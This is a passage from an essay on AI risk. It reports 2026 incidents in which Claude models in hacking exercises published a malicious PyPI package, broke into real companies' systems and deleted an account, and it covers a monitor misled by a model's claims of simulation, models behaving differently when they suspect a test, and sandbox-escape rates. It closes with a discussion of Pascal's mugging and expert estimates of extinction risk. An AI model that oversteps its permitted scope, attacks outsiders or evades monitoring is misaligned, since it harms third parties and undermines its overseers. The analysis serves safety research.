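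- Researchers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when the evidence shows only what the models wrote. An actor who plays a gangster on stage may be quite harmless at home.

The shutdown dispute supports the complaint about sinister stories, since most of the resistance disappeared once the instructions no longer conflicted. Anthropic's blackmail study has a better comparison because it ran the same scenario with and without a motive. This shows what set off the blackmail, but not how often a model would blackmail someone outside a scenario designed to elicit it, as Summerfield and colleagues rightly stress.

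The comparison with actors is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI agent with a real email account sends real emails whatever part it is playing. If the models were only acting, they did not want to hurt Kyle, but a real Kyle would still have received the threat. Role-play matters more for predicting how models will behave elsewhere. If a model blackmails people because the story seems to call for it, it should do so less often where there is no such story.

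Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously. They don't claim that scheming is unlikely in future models.

### Four break-ins

In 2026, models got into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Anthropic described three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth and examined the models' conduct in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

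All four began as "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside company, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. It wasn't told which systems it was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had left off the cyber safeguards it uses on its released models.

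- Claude Mythos 5 learned that a user of the practice network would install a certain software package, and that no package of that name yet existed on PyPI, the public library from which most people install software written in Python. It decided to publish a malicious one there. It spent more than a thousand actions trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which Claude used to enter a security company's live database.
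- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine switched itself off after 24 hours. It searched nearby addresses, decided that strangers' machines were targets for other contestants, and broke into one. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
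- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It also took control of an outside system and read somebody's personal information.

In July, Anthropic treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to think it was attacking a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

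### The evidence that Claude discounted

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's defences against bots looked like those of the real internet. It wrote that an attack on the real PyPI would not be okay, but decided in the same passage that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of a realistic exercise. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

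Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from 11%, the model remarked that its target might be real, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when three steps had passed.

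Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but treated the attack as authorised because it could reach the company's website from the exercise. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always answered that nobody had.

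### Reckless but not malicious

Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It judged the conduct misaligned because the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept going when they could have harmed someone. But it found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

By Ward and colleagues' definition, Claude probably intended the break-ins as a means of finding the hidden text, since it would have had no reason to break in if it had been sure of getting the text anyway. That doesn't mean it wished anybody harm. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to give up without penalty, it took the offer every time within four steps of losing its target. Having a task it could neither complete nor leave was enough to make it break into strangers' computers,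 which is close to what Russell described in his argument with LeCun.

The absence of concealment is only partly reassuring. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when promised that the operators wouldn't read its answer. Tools for examining the network's inner workings also gave weak hints of doubts that it hadn't written down. A model can also defeat a safeguard without planning to. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled a second AI that Anthropic used as a monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

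Other developers have had incidents similar to the break-in at Hugging Face. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

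Such behaviour seems to have been rare. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a search of about 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet. They covered six runs, or about one in 23,500. A much wider search of 481 million records found the fourth incident again and nothing else as serious. But most of those runs probably never gave the model both an impossible task and a way onto the internet, so the rate doesn't show what Claude would do in that situation.

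### Plots or accidents

The break-ins raise the question of whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers scatter evenly around the right one.

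Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency across repeated attempts. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake, which their tasks were not designed to study.

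The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the error is. A nearly perfect model could score close to 1 if its few remaining errors were all variance, and a broken program that gave the same answer to everything would count as highly coherent. The essay also argues that small models in one experiment failed because they lacked ability, which is different from tending to pursue the wrong goal. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and that they had measured only whether errors were consistent across separate attempts.

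A calculation shows why this matters for rare disasters. Suppose a model should never do a certain kind of damage, and score each run as 1 if it does the damage and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of damage is *p*, the average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The incoherence, which is the variance divided by the average squared error, is then 1 − *p*. A model that blackmails someone in 96% of runs therefore has an incoherence of 0.04, while a model that does something terrible in one run out of a thousand has an incoherence of 0.999, whether it did so by accident or by carrying out a careful plan.

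The models in the break-ins were also consistent in ways the study didn't measure. Mythos 5 pursued one plan through more than a thousand actions, getting past one obstacle after another. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the same company in all four of its runs. But the research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. So a model can be persistent within a run and still be hard to predict from one run to the next.

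### When a model suspects a test

Tests measure a propensity well only if the model would act the same way outside them. In one version of the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 first had to decide whether it was in a test or in real use. It said it was in real use in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it committed blackmail in 55.1% of those. When it said it was in a test, it committed blackmail in 6.5% of runs. Taken at face value, these results mean that a test could make a model look far safer than it is.

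In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic recreated the break-ins in a simulation and found that its newest models did serious harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake. One possible explanation is that "test" suggests somebody may be watching, which is a reason to behave well, while "simulation" suggests there is nobody to hurt, which may make good behaviour seem pointless. Tests could therefore understate or overstate how much harm a model would do in real use, and it isn't always clear which.

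What a model writes about its situation may be an excuse for its behavior rather than a cause. Perhaps a model that is about to blackmail someone is also more likely to write that the situation is real. Anthropic tested which it was for the research model by inserting claims into its reasoning during a replay. The model always backed off when the inserted claim was that the target was real, and never did when the claim was that it was simulated. For Mythos 5, more evidence that the internet was real changed what it wrote but not what it did.

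Summerfield and colleagues also caution against saying that models "know" when somebody is testing them. In the study they criticise, models read transcripts and judged fairly accurately which ones came from tests. That doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

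Training may have encouraged the wrong guess by teaching Claude to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, since developers train models largely in simulated environments. In one training task, Mythos 5 decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right, but the same habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from the real world.

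### Rates in September 2026

Anthropic's September assessment compares eight of its models in three simulated scenarios. The first is a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, where "severe harm" includes planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the model can finish its work only by trying to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The third is a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face.

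| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

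The rates don't simply rise or fall with capability. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, and it did much better than Mythos 5. Training seems to explain part of the difference. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, which employees had found more usable and which had behaved only slightly worse in its tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake. LeCun was right that developers can correct such faults, but Anthropic corrected this one only after the model had broken into a real company's database.

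Training can also make harmful behavior more likely. Anthropic deliberately encouraged a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards during training, and that variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

Developers have released newer models since September. The December 2026 network test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured how well the model could carry out an attack, so it doesn't show how often the model would attack someone unprompted.

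The percentages are not forecasts, even for the models in the table, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were correct when they wrote that the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. If they arose in one job out of 10,000, and Mythos 5.1 behaved as it did in the hacking exercise, it would do something severely harmful in about one job out of 30,000. If they arose in one out of ten million, the rate would be about one in 30 million.

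## How probable a harm must be before it deserves precautions

A fault that strikes one job in 30 million might be tolerable if it deletes somebody's files, and intolerable if it could kill everyone. Whether a danger deserves precautions depends on how bad it would be and what the precautions cost, as well as on how likely it is. Arguments about AI often run together three claims:

- **The harm is possible.** Nothing rules it out.
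- **The harm is probable.** It has a substantial chance of happening.
- **The harm is probable enough to act on.** Its chance is high enough to make a particular precaution worth the cost.

A possible harm isn't necessarily a probable one, but even an improbable harm can be worth acting on. Buying a smoke alarm is sensible even though most houses never burn down.

### What the Anthropic employees said

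On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. Several people still working at AI companies publicly agreed with him. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes their posts as a threat. VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduce the posts, which make different claims.

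| Who | What AI could do | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | "kill us all" | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | "kill all humans" | More than 10% | The next decade |
| Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic | Cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None given | Possibly the next few years |
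| Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI | Go badly for humanity in several ways | Did not know his own figure for extinction | None given |

None of these four posts mentions "billions". A disaster that killed four billion people would fit Newport's headline and leave half of humanity alive, so the chance of billions of deaths must be at least as high as the chance of extinction.

Coxon and Marks mainly reported what AI developers believe is possible. The word "could" literally covers even a one-in-a-billion chance, but Coxon clearly meant more than that, since he added that no other human activity was as dangerous. Only Hubinger gave a probability. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

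The posts contain much less about which precautions would be worth taking. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. This shows how much he values safety, but not which precautions would improve it.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denied that Anthropic and OpenAI can build a superintelligence and expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He still wanted outsiders to intervene, because he thought the companies' experiments were reckless. A person can therefore think extinction is unlikely and support precautions anyway.

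### When a precaution pays

Economists often compare a precaution's cost with the average loss it would prevent. By this *expected-value rule*, a precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose that an AI might kill all 8 billion people, and that a precaution would halve the risk. The precaution uses up money and labour that could otherwise have saved 8,000 lives. It breaks even when the probability is

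8,000 / (8,000,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.000002

or 2 in a million, which is about the chance of tossing 19 heads in a row. Hubinger's 10% is 50,000 times as high. Even if he had overestimated the danger by a factor of a thousand, the precaution would easily be worth its cost.

But almost any story can pass this test. Someone could say that super-Gandhi might wish everyone dead next Tuesday, and ask whether the chance is at least 2 in a million. Few people can tell a chance of 2 in a million from one of 2 in a trillion, and agreeing to the larger figure feels modest. Someone else could then make the same argument about Wednesday, or about a different gentle man.

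If half a million such stories each had a 2-in-a-million chance, and no two could come true together, their chances would add up to 100%. A listener who accepted that chance for every story would have to conclude that extinction was certain, and would have spent the equivalent of 4 billion lives on precautions. The rule's arithmetic is sound, but it is a mistake to give each story a probability separately, without considering how many others are equally plausible.

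The rule can also rank dangers strangely. A 60% chance of an accident that kills 50 people amounts to 30 expected deaths, while a one-in-100-million chance of human extinction amounts to about 80. The rule therefore gives a remote chance that nobody can measure priority over an accident that will probably happen.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described an extreme version of the problem in a 2007 blog post called *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a way of writing enormous numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it.

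The threat is extremely improbable, but the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability falls. One common method assigns a lower probability to a hypothesis the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow to the number of victims makes the threat only slightly longer to describe, so its probability falls a little while the number grows beyond comprehension. The probability multiplied by the number of victims is still an enormous expected loss, so anyone following the rule would pay.

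Yudkowsky thought most people would laugh and keep their money. He worried that an AI that always acted on the calculation might neglect the whole Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He did not offer the story as a model for arguing about AI risk, and has since said that people worried about extinction shouldn't base their argument on tiny probabilities.

Bostrom (2009) retold the problem with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. On average, that promise is worth 100 happy days, more than the one day he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

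Pascal was more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the man a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning ten times the money but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much, because he doubted that the man had that much. He loses the wallet because he later agrees on a single probability for every promise, "however extravagantly generous", before he hears how large the promise is.

### When opposite stories cancel

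Every arbitrary threat has an opposite. Pascal's wager was that people should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward, and Yudkowsky mentions the reply that a "Professor God" might admit only atheists to heaven. A reader of his post made the same point about the mugger, writing that refusing to pay might as easily save the victims as kill them. The reader added that typing a certain string of letters could cause deaths in some other universe but could equally prevent them, so the possibility doesn't stop him from typing.

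For a precaution against super-Gandhi, suppose that somebody posts a guard with orders to shoot him if he seems about to kill. The guard might stop him, or might frighten a gentle man into killing everyone. If *a* is the chance that the guard prevents the catastrophe and *b* is the chance that the guard causes it, the expected number of lives saved is

(*a* − *b*) × 8 billion

With the same cost of 8,000 lives, the guard is worth posting only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one in a million.

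| Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Chance of causing it | Lives saved on average | Worth 8,000 lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | None | 24,000 | Yes |
| 3 in a million | 3 in a million | 0 | No |
| 3 in a million | 2.5 in a million | 4,000 | No |
| 3 in a million | 1 in a million | 16,000 | Yes |

The two chances don't have to be exactly equal for the case to fail. With 8 billion lives at stake, a difference of less than one in a million isn't enough. This defence is much weaker against the mugger, because his number is so large that the slightest difference between the two chances would be decisive. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that there is such a difference, since people carry out their threats more often than chance would predict. Others answered that a man who tells an outrageous story for profit gives people a reason to distrust him.

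Two opposing stories about a precaution's effects cancel out when nobody has more reason to believe one than the other. Evidence or a known mechanism can provide that reason. For instance, cutting hacking exercises off from the internet blocks the route that Claude used in the 2026 break-ins, and nobody knows how doing so would cause a break-in.

The guard is a different case because, if super-Gandhi would kill only "arbitrarily", there is no known mechanism by which the guard would save everyone, whereas frightened people do lash out. That difference may decide an otherwise even case against the precaution, as it did when the peaceful country's missiles alarmed its neighbour.

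### Ways to refuse the mugger

The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This justifies refusing the mugger, and it resembles what people do when they cross the road without thinking about meteorites.

It is hard to decide how improbable a harm must be before it can be ignored, and what to apply that threshold to. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in 100,000. They could divide a 10% risk of catastrophe into a million equally likely scenarios, each with a chance of one in 10 million, and ignore all of them. They could also ignore a machine's one-in-a-million chance of exploding each hour, although its chance of exploding within a year is almost 0.9%.

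Small chances can also matter when many people act together. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. One voter has very little chance of deciding a national election, but the election is real and votes decide it, so voting isn't like paying a mugger. Similarly, one engineer may be very unlikely to prevent an AI catastrophe even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. The philosopher William MacAskill says that every decision theory that avoids chasing tiny probabilities has some other very counterintuitive consequence.

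A second approach gives little weight to a threat unless someone can explain how it would come about. After Coxon appeared on television, the psychologist Gary Marcus demanded such an explanation in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would still have to find a way to kill every last person, and said he had never seen anyone work through that step with sophistication. His demand is reasonable, because killing everyone is much harder than mass murder and people would fight back.

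People sometimes know a danger is real before they can explain it. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution, decades before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Colleagues who waited for an explanation before washing their hands let patients die. A beginner at chess can also be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But Semmelweis had counted deaths and the beginner knows how such games end, while nobody has a similar record of outcomes for superintelligent machines.

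Describing a mechanism can also make a harm seem more likely than it is. An account of how an AI builds a laboratory, bribes a technician and releases a virus may sound more convincing than a bare warning, although each added detail makes the story less probable.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more exact discount, which an archived Wikipedia article, *Pascal's mugging*, calls a "leverage penalty". Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to have that power should start with a correspondingly low probability that they do. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the starting probability might be one in 8 billion. About 33 independent clues, each twice as likely if the person has that power as if they don't, would bring it to even odds.

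Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could make people dismiss claims that are probably true. No amount of evidence a human could take in would overcome the penalty for a number as large as the mugger's. The problem is milder with 8 billion. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had to decide whether to report a satellite warning of American missiles as genuine. His post and the screen in front of him were evidence that a great many lives might depend on him, and that evidence was far stronger than 33 clues.

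The third response is a rule for catastrophes. Strong versions of the *precautionary principle* require governments to prevent a possible harm even without proof that it will happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised them because precautions carry risks too. Banning a new drug may kill the patients it would have cured, so a principle that forbids every possible harm forbids both the drug and the ban.

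Sunstein defends a narrower rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, one of them is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up too much. In those cases, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. This would favour building a reliable off switch into a powerful AI when doing so means giving up little, even if nobody could say how likely people were to need it.

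The rule is less helpful when every option has a terrible worst case. Building a superintelligence might kill everyone, but someone can always reply that humanity might fail to stop an engineered plague without one. The rule also needs a way to exclude the mugger, whose threat is worse than any other. Excluding it as too improbable requires the kind of judgement about probability that the rule was meant to avoid.

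### Harm for no stated reason

These responses apply differently to a prediction that a powerful agent will start hurting people arbitrarily, such as the remark about super-Gandhi in the case where nobody can be certain of his character.

The best argument for taking the prediction seriously is that a harm may have a cause nobody has thought of. Someone who said in 2025 that an AI would break into strangers' computers, but couldn't say why, would have been right. People learned only afterwards that one reason was a task that a model could neither finish nor leave. The chances of such causes could add up to well above 2 in a million, like those of the many ways super-Gandhi could turn dangerous.

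Some precautions, such as monitoring an AI and limiting its access, work whatever the cause of the harm, so people can want them without believing a particular explanation of why an AI would harm anyone.

But an arbitrary prediction gives no guidance about what to do. If super-Gandhi might kill for no reason, posting a guard might prompt him to kill, and so might not posting one. The person who was right about the break-ins had many rivals whose unexplained predictions did not come true. Someone who acts on every such warning will have fewer resources left for dangers with known causes. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, they will also hear more warnings, because anyone could control them by inventing a large enough harm.

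The case for a precaution is stronger when it is easy, general and reversible than when it is burdensome, specific or hard to undo, as shooting super-Gandhi would be. Even when a precaution has all three advantages, most of its justification comes from the broad possibility that something will go wrong, and the arbitrary story adds very little.

### Whether AI is a tiny-probability case

Many people who worry about AI reply that this does not apply to them, because they think the probability of harm is far from tiny. Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%, is thousands of times the threshold in the example. Most other published estimates are as high or higher.

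In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

More recent forecasts concern a somewhat smaller disaster. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

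| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If 800 million people died, the precaution in the example would break even at a probability of 20 in a million, or 0.002%. The lowest forecast in the table is 40 times that. Unless these experts' forecasts are far too high, a cheap precaution that really halved the risk would be worth taking in either scenario.

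These estimates could be wrong by a large factor. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that Hubinger's figure was not based on any data, model or observation. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold thinks researchers should explain what might go wrong and leave out the number, because most people will mistake it for an expert measurement.

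Gold is right that the number rests on guesswork, but leaving it out doesn't remove the guesswork. He says AI poses "serious risks", which could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the leader of the researcher survey, argues that every decision to rush or restrict a technology relies on some estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down. Other people can at least challenge an estimate that is stated.

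The survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. AI Impacts also has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part, because respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave the same median of 5%. But this also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. AI Impacts acknowledges the concern that respondents may say "5%" when they mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%.

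Estimates of AI risk can depend more on who is asked than on what those people know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer to a similar question at a public event at Harvard was in the range of 40% to 60%, and attributes much of the difference to people having chosen to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01%, for LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently.

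The estimates also differ in their conditions and time frames. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two figures and Hubinger's are estimates of three different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

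Agreement among estimates isn't always evidence either. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He thinks the models were probably repeating published polls and other human writing. If so, their answers add almost no evidence beyond the surveys they learned from.

Unlike the researchers who spoke out in September, the mugger profits from his threat whether or not it is true. Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, but *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

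The exact probability matters little for cheap precautions and a great deal for expensive ones. Suppose that a ten-year pause in AI development would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and that delays to new medicines would cost 50 million lives. The pause would break even at a probability of

50 million / (8 billion × 0.1) = 6.25%

Someone who accepted Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would favour the pause, and someone who accepted the surveyed researchers' median of 5% would oppose it. If the pause removed a fifth of the risk instead, the threshold would fall to about 3.1% and both would favour it. The surveys estimate the danger, but a government considering a pause would also need to know how much of it the pause would remove.
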